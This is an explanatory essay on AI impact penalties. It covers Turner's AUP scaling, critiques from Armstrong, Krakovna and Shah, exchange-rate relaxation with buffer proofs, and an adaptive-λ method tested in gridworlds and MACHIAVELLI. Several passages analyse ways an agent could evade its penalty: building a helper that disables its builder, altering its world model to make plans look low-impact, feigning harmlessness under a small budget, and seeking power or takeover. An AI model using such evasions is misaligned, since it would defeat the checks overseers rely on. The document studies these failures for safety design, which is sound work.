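A small inaction gap makes the penalty sensitive to estimation errors. For an agent close to a goal worth 1 point, with γ = 0.996, the gap is about 0.004. Suppose the agent overestimates the value of the state after a harmless sideways step by 0.002. Dividing by Q*(s,∅), which is close to 1, gives a scaled penalty of 0.002. Dividing by the inaction gap gives 0.5, half the penalty for a real step towards the goal. If the agent underestimates the gap as 0.001, the penalty for a real step roughly quadruples.

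The gap shrinks as γ approaches 1. Shorter time steps also shrink it, because waiting a hundredth of a second reduces attainable reward less than waiting a second. The agents for which Turner designed the formula would presumably estimate values very well, but they would need that accuracy because they would also look far ahead and act quickly.

If waiting is as good as any other action, the gap is zero and the formula is undefined. Turner's rule is that the agent then does nothing. This is sensible for an agent waiting for a kettle to boil. But if γ is exactly 1 and the task has no deadline, waiting one more step never lowers the reward the agent can attain, so the gap is zero at every step and the agent never begins. Even with γ below 1, estimation errors can move the agent back and forth across this boundary, because actions of equal value seldom have exactly equal estimates. The agent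 must wait if the no-op's estimate is slightly higher, but if another action's estimate is higher, that action receives the full penalty of λ/γ even though it is no better than waiting.

Turner regarded the choice of no-op as the last arbitrary part of the design and thought that a random action would probably do as well. He argued that a random action would cause trouble only if it systematically helped the agent gain attainable reward, but a harmful one can cause trouble too. Suppose an agent compares its choice with the average of five possible actions. One ends the episode with nothing, one brings the agent a step closer to its goal, and three, including standing still, leave its prospects unchanged. At γ = 0.996, the step forward has a scaled penalty of 1.004. Standing still is so much better than the average that it has a penalty of 0.98, so the agent would now be penalized for doing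 nothing.

### Ways to change the divisor

A good opportunity enlarges the inaction gap even if the agent never takes it. Suppose waiting is worth 10 points, and a plan to gain control of a resource is worth 20. If this is the best plan available, its first step has a penalty of λ/γ. If another plan worth 110 points is also available, the gap grows from 10 to 100 and the penalty for the lesser plan falls to a tenth. The reader who distrusted Turner's method thought this might give an agent an incentive to forgo colonizing distant galaxies so that it could take complete control of the Milky Way with a smaller penalty.

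Turner thought that limiting the reward to the range from 0 to 1 would contain the problem. A reasonable plan should then usually earn at least about 20% of the maximum, so the best plan could earn at most about five times as much. He admitted he didn't know what would happen if the expected reward from reasonable plans was very low.

Stuart Armstrong raised a more basic problem, which is that an agent can change V*(s) by restricting its own future actions, because V*(s) is the most it can attain with the actions that will be open to it. The numerator and the divisor both consist of such values, so the agent can alter both.

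Armstrong's example builds on a point first made by a reader called Ofer. An agent takes N turns to build a second agent that will pursue R on its behalf. If the helper is ready on time, it is programmed to restrain its builder for one turn before starting work. If it is ready a turn late, it starts immediately. Pausing for a turn during construction therefore loses no reward. Suppose continuing and pausing are each worth 50 points and the best available action is worth 50.1. The inaction gap is 0.1, but the difference between continuing and pausing is 0, and so is the penalty for continuing.

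The example works only if building the helper is close to optimal but not optimal. If it were the best action, the gap would also be zero, and Turner's rule would make the agent pause.

That rule offers no protection once the helper exists. Turner had argued that an agent couldn't neutralize the penalty without destroying its own ability to earn more reward. Another reader replied that the helper could cripple its builder, so that all the builder's actions had the same value, and then pursue R without restraint. The builder's numerator and inaction gap would both be zero. The builder would have to do nothing, but it would lose nothing by this because the helper would be pursuing R.

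Armstrong later said that the helper was only a clear illustration. He compared the general problem to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and in another example he replaced the helper with a rock.

Turner basically agreed with this diagnosis. He already counted the incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible among the main remaining problems, and he wondered whether some other design could remove it. But he did not think that Armstrong's objection doomed the approach. People had declared earlier versions of AUP hopeless over problems that he then solved by changing the design. None of his changes had solved this problem, which he took as some, but not strong, evidence that it was harder. Armstrong answered that the record could equally support the opposite forecast, because he had kept finding ways to break impact measures that others believed in. He conceded that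 this proposal had been harder to break than usual.

### Objections to using the agent's own reward

Victoria Krakovna, lead author on relative reachability, objected that the task reward and the penalty now directly oppose each other. She expected the agent either to pursue R as if there were no penalty or to do nothing, depending on λ. This happens in the k-step task, where the agent takes the same shortest route as an unpenalized agent below the limit and doesn't start above it.

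She proposed a test with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, does that and also takes over the world, or does nothing. To pass, the agent must do the first rather than just switch between the other two as λ changes. The formula can pass a simple version. Suppose the modest plan has a 90% chance of success and the takeover plan 99%, each needs five advancing steps, and the first step commits the agent to one of them. The first step of the modest plan lowers the agent's attainable reward, so that step has no penalty. With γ close to 1, the modest plan scores 0.9 − 4λ and the takeover plan 0.99 − 5λ. The agent therefore chooses the modest plan for any λ between 0.09 and about 0.22.

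With 20 advancing steps, no λ makes the agent choose the modest plan. The agent takes over the world when λ is below about 0.05 and does nothing when it is higher. The modest plan beats the takeover only when λ is above 0.09, where doing nothing is better than either. A takeover that needed many more steps than the modest plan would be easier to deter, but a very capable agent might need only a few.

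Rohin Shah, who summarized the proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought own-reward AUP was a poor proxy for power. An agent that isn't pursuing an auxiliary goal keeps changing its prospects for that goal, and those changes are some evidence of its power. But an agent that predicts the world perfectly and follows the best plan for R never discovers that it can earn more than it expected. In his view, the formula amounts to an instruction to pursue R, but not in the long term.

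Shah supported this with two calculations for a predictable world where reward depends only on the current state. In the first, every step of the best plan has a scaled penalty of 1/γ for as long as some action is better than waiting. He concluded that the total penalty is infinite, so the agent can never follow the best plan. But he did not discount the penalties. With discounting, the total is at most λ/(γ(1−γ)), or about 11λ at γ = 0.9, so the agent can still follow the plan if λ is small. His broader point still holds, because the penalty depends on how close the agent's actions are to the best ones, not on whether they gain power.

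The other calculation replaces the inaction gap with a constant and assumes that nothing changes while the agent waits. As long as the agent never does worse than waiting, the penalty is equivalent to penalizing the agent for being in each later state, in proportion to V* there. The penalty still grows as the agent's prospects improve, so changing the divisor does not remove the objection. Shah compared both versions to satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough result, and to quantilization, in which it picks at random from the better actions. He preferred those methods because they are simpler.

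Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory manager. The owner asks for many paperclips this month but threatens to fire the manager for expanding capacity or upgrading machines. Shah replied that this makes sense only because the owner has named the forbidden actions. He couldn't tell whether it would also rule out repairing a broken machine, making people work longer hours, or finding steel with fewer defects. He also didn't know what it would mean to pursue a cure for cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer.

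Krakovna's other main objection was that own-reward AUP cannot prevent ordinary side effects, even in principle. The vase robot, for example, scores 1 for its direct route and 0.9 for its detour. Neither route is penalized, because neither makes the robot more able to reach B than waiting would, so the robot breaks the vase whatever the value of λ. Krakovna's own example was an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. The formula would penalize it for reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic.

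Turner accepted that the method would do badly in SafeLife. He had designed it against power-seeking, which he considered the main danger from very capable systems. A smart enough system might also avoid breaking vases to stay out of trouble, as long as people still had power over it. Krakovna doubted that power-seeking was the main danger, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war can be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world.

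She also said nobody had validated the method experimentally. Turner called this incorrect but conceded that he hadn't validated it thoroughly. The only test was the off-switch level, which has no vase to break and no way to gain power except by avoiding shutdown.

Other readers noticed that the formula penalizes useful work. For example, it penalizes a paperclip-making agent for moving its arm towards the wire, which the agent has to do before it can earn any reward. Turner agreed that it was strange to penalize an agent for moving towards its objective. When he finished the 2020 series, he thought there was a 65% chance that penalizing an agent's gains for its own goal was the better approach for superhuman systems. He later concluded instead that penalizing the average gain across many goals gives more sensible incentives.

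## Starting strict and relaxing the penalty

The designer still has to choose λ, whatever the divisor. They can find a workable value by starting with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then reducing it until the agent becomes useful.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which predates AUP, describes this approach as tuning a dial and gives reasons to doubt that it is safe. A designer might relax the penalty a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. There might also be no useful range.

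Turner nevertheless adopted the idea in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, his 2018 proposal with the paperclip device. The designers start with a small budget N and raise it slowly. They can't know which plans the step from N to N + 1 will allow until they try it, so Turner wanted them to stop as soon as the agent was useful.

Turner saw another advantage in starting with a small budget. A misaligned agent with a large budget might pretend to be harmless. With a small budget, the same agent can do little damage, and he expected it to pursue its goal as well as the budget allowed. This assumes the agent won't hold back for the benefit of a later version with a larger budget.

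### The exchange rate

The 2018 proposal didn't say how slowly to raise N. Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, took up that question two years later: TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, works with the exchange rate, which is how much impact the agent will accept for one unit of utility. It is the inverse of λ, written E here. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

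utility(plan) − impact(plan)/E.

For a reinforcement learning agent, utility is the discounted reward for the whole plan, and impact is the total discounted penalty before it is multiplied by λ. In the 2018 formula, E equals N times the impact of one paperclip, and raising E relaxes the penalty.

Turner illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn earns 20 dollars in 1 hour, tending a garden 15 dollars in 1 hour, and a newspaper route 45 dollars in 4 hours. Money stands for utility and time for impact, so E is in hours per dollar and 1/E is what an hour is worth to the worker. The table adds staying at home, which scores 0.

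| Value of an hour | E | Mowing | Garden | Newspapers | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.04 | −5 | −10 | −55 | stay at home |
| $11.25 | 0.089 | 8.75 | 3.75 | 0 | mow |
| $8.33 | 0.12 | 11.67 | 6.67 | 11.67 | mow or deliver |
| $5 | 0.2 | 15 | 10 | 25 | deliver |

The newspaper route pays 11.25 dollars an hour on average, but someone who values an hour at slightly less than that should still mow. Compared with mowing, the route takes 3 more hours and earns 25 more dollars, or 8.33 dollars for each extra hour. The best choice therefore changes from mowing to the route at E = 3/25, or 0.12 hours per dollar. The garden is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same time.

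In general, a plan b with more utility and more impact than plan a overtakes it when

E > (impact of b − impact of a) / (utility of b − utility of a).

When E is low enough, the agent picks the plan with the least impact, however useful the others are, and when E is high enough, it acts as if there were no penalty. Turner also proves that each plan is best over at most one unbroken range of E, so once the agent abandons a plan, it doesn't return to it as E rises.

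As a designer raises E, each switch also gains less utility per unit of extra impact than the one before. The newspaper route adds 0.089 hours of impact per dollar compared with staying at home, but 0.12 compared with mowing.

### A buffer before the first catastrophe

The utility in these formulas comes from the goal the designers wrote down, which may be wrong, so a catastrophic plan can have the highest utility. The important quantity is how far E can rise after a reasonable plan becomes best and before a catastrophic one does.

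Let E_r be an exchange rate by which a reasonable plan is sure to have become best, and E_c a rate below which no catastrophic plan can be best. Turner calls the range of plans α-buffered, for a positive number α, if

E_c ≥ (1 + α) × E_r.

With α = 1, for example, catastrophic plans can't become best until E is at least twice what it was when reasonable plans appeared.

The vase robot has a wide buffer if breaking the vase counts as the catastrophe. The detour has a utility of 0.9 and an impact of 10 paperclips, while the direct route has a utility of 1 and an impact of 110 paperclips. The robot starts taking the detour at E = 10/0.9, or about 11 paperclips, and starts breaking the vase at E = (110 − 10)/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 paperclips. The ratio of the second value to the first is 90, so α is 89.

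A designer of a more complex agent can't list all its plans. Turner therefore gives a condition that needs only four numbers. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1. Let I_c be the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan and I_r the largest impact of any reasonable plan, leaving out plans that another plan beats without having more impact. Let u_high and u_low be the utilities of the best and worst reasonable plans. The range is α-buffered if

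(I_c / I_r) × (u_high − u_low) ≥ 1 + α.

If every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of the reasonable plans, and the utilities of the reasonable plans span 0.3, the left side is 10 × 0.3 = 3. This guarantees α = 2.

The proof applies the overtaking rule twice. Take the largest reasonable impact as 1, so that catastrophes start at 10.

1. A plan that isn't useful enough has a utility below u_low. The best reasonable plan has at least 0.3 more utility and at most 1 more unit of impact, so it overtakes every such plan by E = 1/0.3, or about 3.3.
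2. A catastrophic plan has to beat doing nothing, which has no impact. It can gain at most 1 unit of utility and costs at least 10 units of impact, so it can't become best before E = 10/1 = 10.

The second threshold is three times the first. Between them, the agent chooses a plan that is useful and not catastrophic.

Turner tightens the second step by comparing the catastrophe with a reasonable plan instead of with doing nothing. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, the catastrophe adds at most 0.6 utility and at least 9 units of impact, so it needs an E of at least 15. The ratio is now 4.5, so α is 3.5. (The post gives α as 4.5, which is the value of 1 + α.) A catastrophe also has to beat the best reasonable plan, whose utility here is at least 0.7, and this requires an E of at least 9/0.3 = 30. The same numbers therefore guarantee α = 8.

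The spread of 0.3 matters because the theorem is about a whole class of plans. Turner also derived a limit on when a single plan becomes best, but it is useless in practice. If the next-best plan has only 0.0000001 less utility, the limit is ten million times the first plan's impact. A designer who would accept either plan doesn't need to know when one replaces the other.

Turner conceded that designers would still have to estimate the ratio of impacts informally. He thought they would at least be estimating the right quantity, instead of assuming the penalty was probably severe enough.

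### Is there a useful range to find?

The theorem addresses the worry about a sudden jump only when its condition holds. If the least harmful useful plan has as much impact as a catastrophe, the left side of the condition is at most 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* raises this concern: news alone that an AI had done something might affect economic policy or the development of later AIs, so any useful act could count as a large impact. The objection is strongest for measures like that paper's, which compare the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. AUP compares each action with a pause and measures only the difference in what the agent can attain.

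Naiff and Goel object in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that relaxing the penalty works only if the agent passes smoothly from safe and useless to harmful and effective. Otherwise the range between the two may be unstable and hard to find. The designers may also fail to notice that they have left this range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

Existing experiments give some support to a smooth transition. In the gridworld Options, side effects returned only at small values of λ, so Turner and colleagues suggested lowering λ just until the agent became effective. The range of λ in which the agent finishes and still spares the crate may be modest. By the earlier rough calculation, it spares the crate when λ is above about 0.25 and never finishes when λ is above 1, so the top of the range is at most about 4 times the bottom.

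The SafeLife results look smoother, with reward and side effects rising together as the penalty weakened. Removing the penalty nearly doubled the side effects while adding almost no reward, much as the rule about worsening deals would predict. But nothing in SafeLife is catastrophic in the relevant sense, and its side effects are easy to count.

Those agents also trained in the opposite order, from a light penalty to a heavy one, so that they wouldn't settle into doing nothing. Turner's theorem assumes an agent that finds the best plan at every E. If a designer relaxes the penalty during a single training run, the agent may stay idle well past E_r, and the designer may keep raising E because of it. Training a new agent for each value avoids the problem but takes longer.

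### Why the starting value needs a unit

The buffer is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the impact measure. Measuring the odd jobs in minutes moves the switch to newspapers from 0.12 hours per dollar to 7.2 minutes per dollar, and every other threshold also grows sixtyfold. The theorem therefore holds whatever the units, but for the same reason the designer can't use it to decide where to start.

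Turner sets this as an exercise. A team has proved that its agent has a buffer with α = 1, and plans to start at E = 1 and raise E modestly. The team has no reason to think that E = 1 is safe.

When the vase robot's auxiliary rewards are in points, the detour is best between E = 1.1 and E = 100, so at E = 1 the robot stands still. If the designer instead expresses those rewards in thousands of points, the raw penalties shrink a thousandfold and the detour is best between E = 0.0011 and E = 0.1. The upper limit is still about 90 times the lower one, but at E = 1 the robot now breaks the vase on the first trial.

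Turner proposes starting with E equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. At the starting value, as with a budget of N = 1, no plan with more than one paperclip's worth of impact can score higher than doing nothing. This is safe as long as every catastrophe has a larger impact than a paperclip, an assumption that is much easier to justify than any particular value of λ. The robot starts taking the detour when E reaches 12 paperclips, and it would break the vase only after nearly a thousand more increases.

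If each added step is no larger than α × E_r, the search can't jump over the useful range. A step of one paperclip should meet this condition for any task that needs many paperclips' worth of impact, but the search may be very slow. If reasonable plans first become best at 100,000 paperclips, the designers need about 100,000 trials.

Multiplying E would be faster, and the multiplier needs no unit. If E is still below E_r, multiplying it by 1 + α can't take it past E_c. With α = 1, doubling from one paperclip passes 100,000 after 17 steps. Overestimating α is dangerous, because one step can then skip from below E_r to above E_c. For example, if reasonable plans become best at 70,000 paperclips and catastrophic ones at 105,000, α is only 0.5, and doubling takes E from 65,536 to 131,072.

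### When the plans or the measure change

The theorem assumes that utility has an upper limit. In the example with α = 2, suppose one catastrophic plan has a utility of 5 instead of at most 1. It can beat doing nothing at E = 10/5 = 2, but the reasonable plans are not sure to have appeared until E = 3.3. Dividing all utilities by 5 restores the range from 0 to 1, but it also shrinks the spread among the reasonable plans to 0.06, and the condition fails. A limit therefore helps only if reasonable plans come fairly close to it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* calls for a limit that the AI can approach without much difficulty.

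The set of plans must also stay fixed. Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a reasonable plan with utility 0.7 and impact 100, or carry out a catastrophic plan with utility 1 and impact 1,000. Impacts are in units of one paperclip, as measured during testing. The reasonable plan becomes best at E = 143 and the catastrophic one at E = 3,000. The designers find that the agent works well at E = 200 and stop there, which seems to leave a fifteenfold margin.

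The agent then learns something that lowers the measured impact of the catastrophic plan, though the plan may be as harmful as before. For example, demolishing a house has less measured impact once the agent can rebuild it in a second.

| Impact of the catastrophic plan | It becomes best at E = | Its score at E = 200 | Score of the reasonable plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | −4 | 0.2 | reasonable |
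| 400 | 1,000 | −1 | 0.2 | reasonable |
| 160 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | tie |
| 150 | 167 | 0.25 | 0.2 | catastrophic |

At an impact of 150, the agent chooses the catastrophe even though nobody has changed E. Relaxing the penalty slowly did not prevent this, because the buffer shrank after the designers had stopped relaxing it. If the impact falls below about 143, no setting makes the agent both useful and safe. A low enough E still keeps the agent idle, but as E rises, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to choosing the catastrophe.

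A current impact unit does protect the buffer when a new ability shrinks every plan's impact by the same factor, but not when it shrinks the catastrophic plan's impact more than the others'. Suppose every impact becomes 20 times smaller, so that the reasonable plan has an impact of 5 and the catastrophic one 50. Their thresholds fall to 7 and 150, and an agent that still has E = 200 chooses the catastrophe, although the ratio between the thresholds hasn't changed. If the impact of a paperclip also falls twentyfold and the designers keep N fixed at 200, E falls to 10 and the agent keeps to the reasonable plan.

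Recent theory gives a reason to expect the available plans to worsen as agents improve. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed but imperfect goal about outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe. For example, a coding agent that acted at random on an electricity grid's software would do little harm, because it would need skill to get its changes accepted. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount yields valuable outcomes. That result supports the hope of a useful middle range, although it concerns limits on capability, not impact. Their work also suggests that a setting tested on a weaker agent may not suit a stronger one.

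The impact measure can change even if the agent gains no new ability. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent computes impact with its own model of the world, and that a better model may no longer rank plans as people would. The agent also has an incentive to alter its model so that its plans appear to have little impact. The designers would then have to detect every substantial change to the model and repeat the whole procedure from a low E after each one.

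### The temptation to go one step further

Abram Demski, who gave Turner feedback on the 2018 proposal, objected that gradually increasing the allowed impact tempts people to be greedy. Each increase so far has done no visible harm, and the next might make the agent more useful. Turner agreed, but he defended the scheme because he saw no way to find the lowest workable and safe level of impact automatically without relying on human values. He preferred gradual increases to a method with no adjustable setting, where nobody would know beforehand how much impact the agent would tolerate. He also liked being able to learn from trials. He left open whether some general level of impact might be good enough for every agent.

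The robot behaves in exactly the same way between 12 and 999 paperclips, so the designers can't learn from hundreds of harmless increases what will happen at 1,001. A rule to stop at the first useful plan would prevent the damage, but only if people follow it. Turner's own list, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, includes competitive and social pressure to cut corners on safety, especially where safety measures add training time, as a slow start would.

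*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* proposes relaxing the penalty in response to evidence instead of usefulness. An AI that is learning what people value would start with an impact penalty, which would fade as the AI gathered evidence that it had found the right goal. This gives a reason for each increase in allowed impact, but someone still has to decide how much impact a given amount of evidence justifies. Overman and Bayati automate the adjustment of λ.

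### A price or a hard limit

When the penalty is impact divided by E, enough utility can outweigh any amount of impact. In a comment on Turner's post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would probably involve taking over the universe. He wanted the agent to choose the most useful plan whose impact stays within a fixed limit. Turner replied that utility is at most 1. With that bound, Hobson's plan could beat doing nothing only if E were at least 10⁵⁰.

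With a hard limit on impact, the buffer doesn't depend on the utilities. If catastrophes have 10 times the impact of the reasonable plan, the limit can rise tenfold before a catastrophe becomes available, so α = 9. Turner still preferred a penalty, partly because it tends to leave a larger buffer and partly because it is easier to compute. He also proved that any plan that becomes best under a penalty also becomes best under some hard limit, and that these plans appear in the same order as either one is relaxed.

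The reverse isn't true. A job that pays 25 dollars for 2 hours would be the best choice under a two-hour limit, but it isn't the best choice at any price per hour. It pays only 5 dollars more than mowing for the extra hour, and someone who values an hour that little would rather deliver newspapers. As the price falls, the best choice changes directly from the one-hour mowing job to the four-hour newspaper job.

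This can matter for safety. Suppose a modest plan has utility 0.2 and impact 10, while a catastrophic plan has utility 1 and impact 40.

| Plans | Hard limit at which the safe plan appears | Hard limit at which the harmful plan appears | E at which the safe plan appears | E at which the harmful plan appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase robot | 10 | 110 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Modest and catastrophic plan | 10 | 40 | never | 40 |

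The penalty works better than a hard limit for the vase robot. A hard limit of 110 lets the robot break the vase for an extra 0.1 points, since impact within the limit isn't penalized. But in the other example, the penalized agent goes straight from doing nothing to the catastrophic plan, no matter how slowly the designer raises E. The modest plan would overtake doing nothing only at E = 50, and by then the agent already prefers the catastrophic plan. With any hard limit between 10 and 40, the agent chooses the modest plan.

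With three such plans, and a catastrophe that has the maximum utility and 10 times the impact of the reasonable plan, the penalty gives the wider buffer only if the reasonable plan earns more than about 53% of the maximum utility. A designer could also impose both the penalty and a hard limit, which means choosing two numbers instead of one. In the second example, a hard limit of 20 excludes the catastrophe, and at E = 60 the modest plan scores slightly above zero.

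## Adjusting λ from observed harm

Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, adjusts λ while the agent is in use, based on the harm the agent does. The user chooses a tolerated rate of harm, α (unrelated to the buffer α of the last section), and a simple rule raises or lowers λ after every action. The method has no divisor because they expect the adjustment of λ to make one unnecessary.

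At each step the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

U(s,a) − λₜ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(s,a) − qᵢ(s,a₀)|.

U is any score for how useful the action is, and a₀ is a safe default such as doing nothing. The qᵢ can be attainable utilities, as in AUP, but they can also be ratings from a language model or any other numerical score. Ties go to the default. The agent then acts, and the user or a monitor reports a loss ℓₜ between 0 (no harm) and 1. The next λ is

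λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ℓₜ − α),

where η is the step size.

Suppose the vase robot makes the same trip every day, with a new vase each time. The direct route scores 1 with a penalty of 11, the detour scores 0.9 with a penalty of 1, and standing still, the default, scores 0. The user tolerates a broken vase on 20% of trips and sets η = 0.1 and λ₀ = 0. A broken vase then raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, and a harmless trip lowers it by 0.02.

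| Trip | λ | What the robot does | Loss | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | breaks the vase | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | takes the detour | 0 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.06 | takes the detour | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.04 | takes the detour | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | takes the detour | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | breaks the vase | 1 | 0.08 |

The cycle repeats, and the robot breaks exactly one vase in five. Any fixed λ between 0.01 and 0.9 would have prevented all of the breakage. The rule keeps relaxing the penalty until harm occurs, so a user who sets α at 20% should expect a harm rate of about 20% wherever causing harm increases the robot's reward.

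### Conformal decision theory

The update rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023). Conformal prediction, an older statistical method, turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the right answer with a chosen frequency. A robot could use it to draw a region around each pedestrian's predicted position and stay out of those regions. But a wrong prediction about someone far away also enlarges the regions, which may leave the robot nowhere to go. *Conformal Decision Theory* adjusts the robot's decisions directly from the losses they produce, without constructing sets.

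The guarantee requires the decision rule to be "eventually safe", which means there is some level of caution such that, if λ keeps the rule at least that cautious for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is acceptably low. K can be more than 1 because even a very cautious robot may need a few steps to get out of someone's way.

They tested the method on recorded pedestrian traffic, with λ as the weight on keeping away from people and 2 metres as the target distance. A robot that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds and hit someone. One with a fixed, heavy weight never arrived. The adaptive robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at step sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000, but collided at 50. In the collision-free runs it still came within about 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a person, which is allowed because the limit applies to an average. The test covered only one scene with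 one starting point, but it shows that step size can affect whether the robot hits someone.

### The guarantee

For the AUP-style penalty, let λ̄ be the weight at which the agent always takes the default. It is the largest value, over all states and actions, of

(U(s,a) − U(s,a₀)) / penalty(s,a),

or zero if no action is more useful than the default. For the vase robot the ratio is 1/11 for the direct route and 0.9/1 for the detour, so λ̄ is 0.9. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step t is at most

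α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1).

The proof is short. Adding up all the updates gives

average loss = α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀) / (η(t + 1)).

This is an equality, so the average differs from α only by how far λ has moved. λ can't exceed λ̄ + η because one update adds at most η, and once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes the harmless default and λ can't rise. Replacing λₜ₊₁ with λ̄ + η gives the bound. The argument doesn't depend on how the states arise, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them.

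The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a λ₀ no higher than λ̄ + η, and a positive penalty for every action other than the default. If a harmful action had no penalty, λ could rise forever without discouraging it. The basic rule also has no floor, so if an agent never gets the chance to do harm, its λ falls below zero and the penalty becomes a bonus for having an impact. A designer can set a floor of zero without losing the upper bound, because the floor can only raise λ.

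After 100 trips, the theorem's upper bound for the vase robot is 30% broken vases, and the actual figure is 20%. The bound is loose partly because λ̄ depends on the harmless detour, whereas λ only has to be high enough to rule out the harmful actions. Overman and Bayati show that λ is always high enough if it equals the largest gain in usefulness over the default divided by the smallest penalty for any harmful action. Here that value is 1/11, which lowers the allowance above α from 10/(t + 1) to about 1.9/(t + 1). A penalty that singles out harmful actions therefore shortens the adjustment period.

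### Scale returns through λ̄

The average loss eventually settles at or below α whatever the units, so dropping the divisor doesn't weaken the long-run guarantee. But it can change how long the loss takes to settle. λ̄ is a difference in usefulness divided by a penalty, so if all penalties shrink a hundredfold, λ̄ grows a hundredfold. With λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, raising λ̄ from 1 to 100 raises the numerator of the last term from 1/0.1 + 1 = 11 to 100/0.1 + 1 = 1,001.

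| | λ̄ = 1 | λ̄ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator of the last term | 11 | 1,001 |
| Allowance above α after 1,000 steps | 1.1 percentage points | more than 100 points, so no limit |
| Steps until the allowance is 1 point | 1,100 | 100,100 |
| Harmful actions in a row, worst case, α = 0.1 | 12 | 1,112 |

The last row follows from an example that Overman and Bayati use to show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The agent has one harmful action and one default, and it prefers the harmful action whenever λ is below λ̄. Each harmful action raises λ by 0.09, so λ passes 1 after 12 harmful actions and passes 100 after 1,112.

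Penalties can also be too large for the step size. If the designer writes the vase robot's auxiliary rewards in hundredths of a point, the detour is best only for λ between 0.0001 and 0.009. The first broken vase raises λ to 0.08, far above that range. The robot stands still for four trips while λ falls back to 0, then breaks another vase. It still breaks a vase on one trip in five, but it no longer takes the detour, so it reaches B only on the trips when it breaks a vase. The guarantee limits harm but does not ensure usefulness, a gap that Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge in their method.

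Multiplying η by the same factor as λ̄ restores the original behaviour in both cases. The designer no longer has to choose λ, but η is measured in the same units and is just as hard to interpret without knowing those units. Dividing the penalty by a paperclip's worth of impact, or by SCALE(s), would cancel a common factor in the auxiliary rewards, so the same η would work for both versions of the robot.

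Starting with a large λ₀, as in manual relaxation, avoids the early run of harm. The average loss then never exceeds α, but the agent may be idle for a long time. If λ₀ is 100, λ̄ is 1, and η and α are both 0.1, λ falls by 0.01 per step and the agent takes only the default action for 9,900 steps.

### A gridworld with seasons

Overman and Bayati compared the adaptive rule with a fixed λ in a 10-by-12 grid with eight species. The temperature rises and falls every 50 steps, and more creatures appear when it is warm. The agent scores higher the closer it gets to the far corner, and its default is to stay where it is. A step counts as harmful if the agent ends it in a cell with any creatures. Each auxiliary goal is to avoid harming one species. Both agents used the same raw penalty, so the experiment doesn't test whether a divisor would have helped the fixed λ.

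With λ fixed at 0.2, 22.5% of steps were harmful. With α = 0.225, the adaptive agent had almost the same harm rate, 22.9%, but a higher total reward, 70 compared with 62. Its harm rate also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3 for the fixed λ. This is largely a result of the update rule, which makes the gap between the average loss and α equal to the distance λ has moved, divided by η and by the 1,000 steps in each run.

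A second test put both agents in identical copies of the grid for 70 steps, once in summer and once in winter.

| Season | Agent | Creatures harmed | Longest wait, in steps | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | λ = 0.2 | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | α = 0.225 | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | λ = 0.2 | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | α = 0.225 | 55 | 12 | 36 |

In winter the adaptive agent explored more and harmed almost three times as many creatures, 55 against 19. Over both seasons it harmed slightly more, 116 against 107. Overman and Bayati consider the winter result the right trade, because each cell holds fewer creatures then and the stakes are lower. But these figures count creatures, so they already reflect the lower density. The loss is 1 whether a step harms one creature or ten, so the rule limits how often the agent does harm but not how many creatures it harms each time.

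The summer result is odd in a different way, because the fixed agent waited longer and still did more harm. The definition of harm may explain this. Taken literally, it includes staying in a cell where creatures have appeared, so waiting isn't harmless, but the theorem requires a harmless default.

### Two text games

Overman and Bayati also tested the rule on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of choose-your-own-adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. At each step the agent has about five options. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each option's usefulness from 0 to 10. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the option with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum, so the agent wasn't penalized for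 violations it couldn't avoid.

Overman and Bayati ran each setting ten times for 100 steps, with λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
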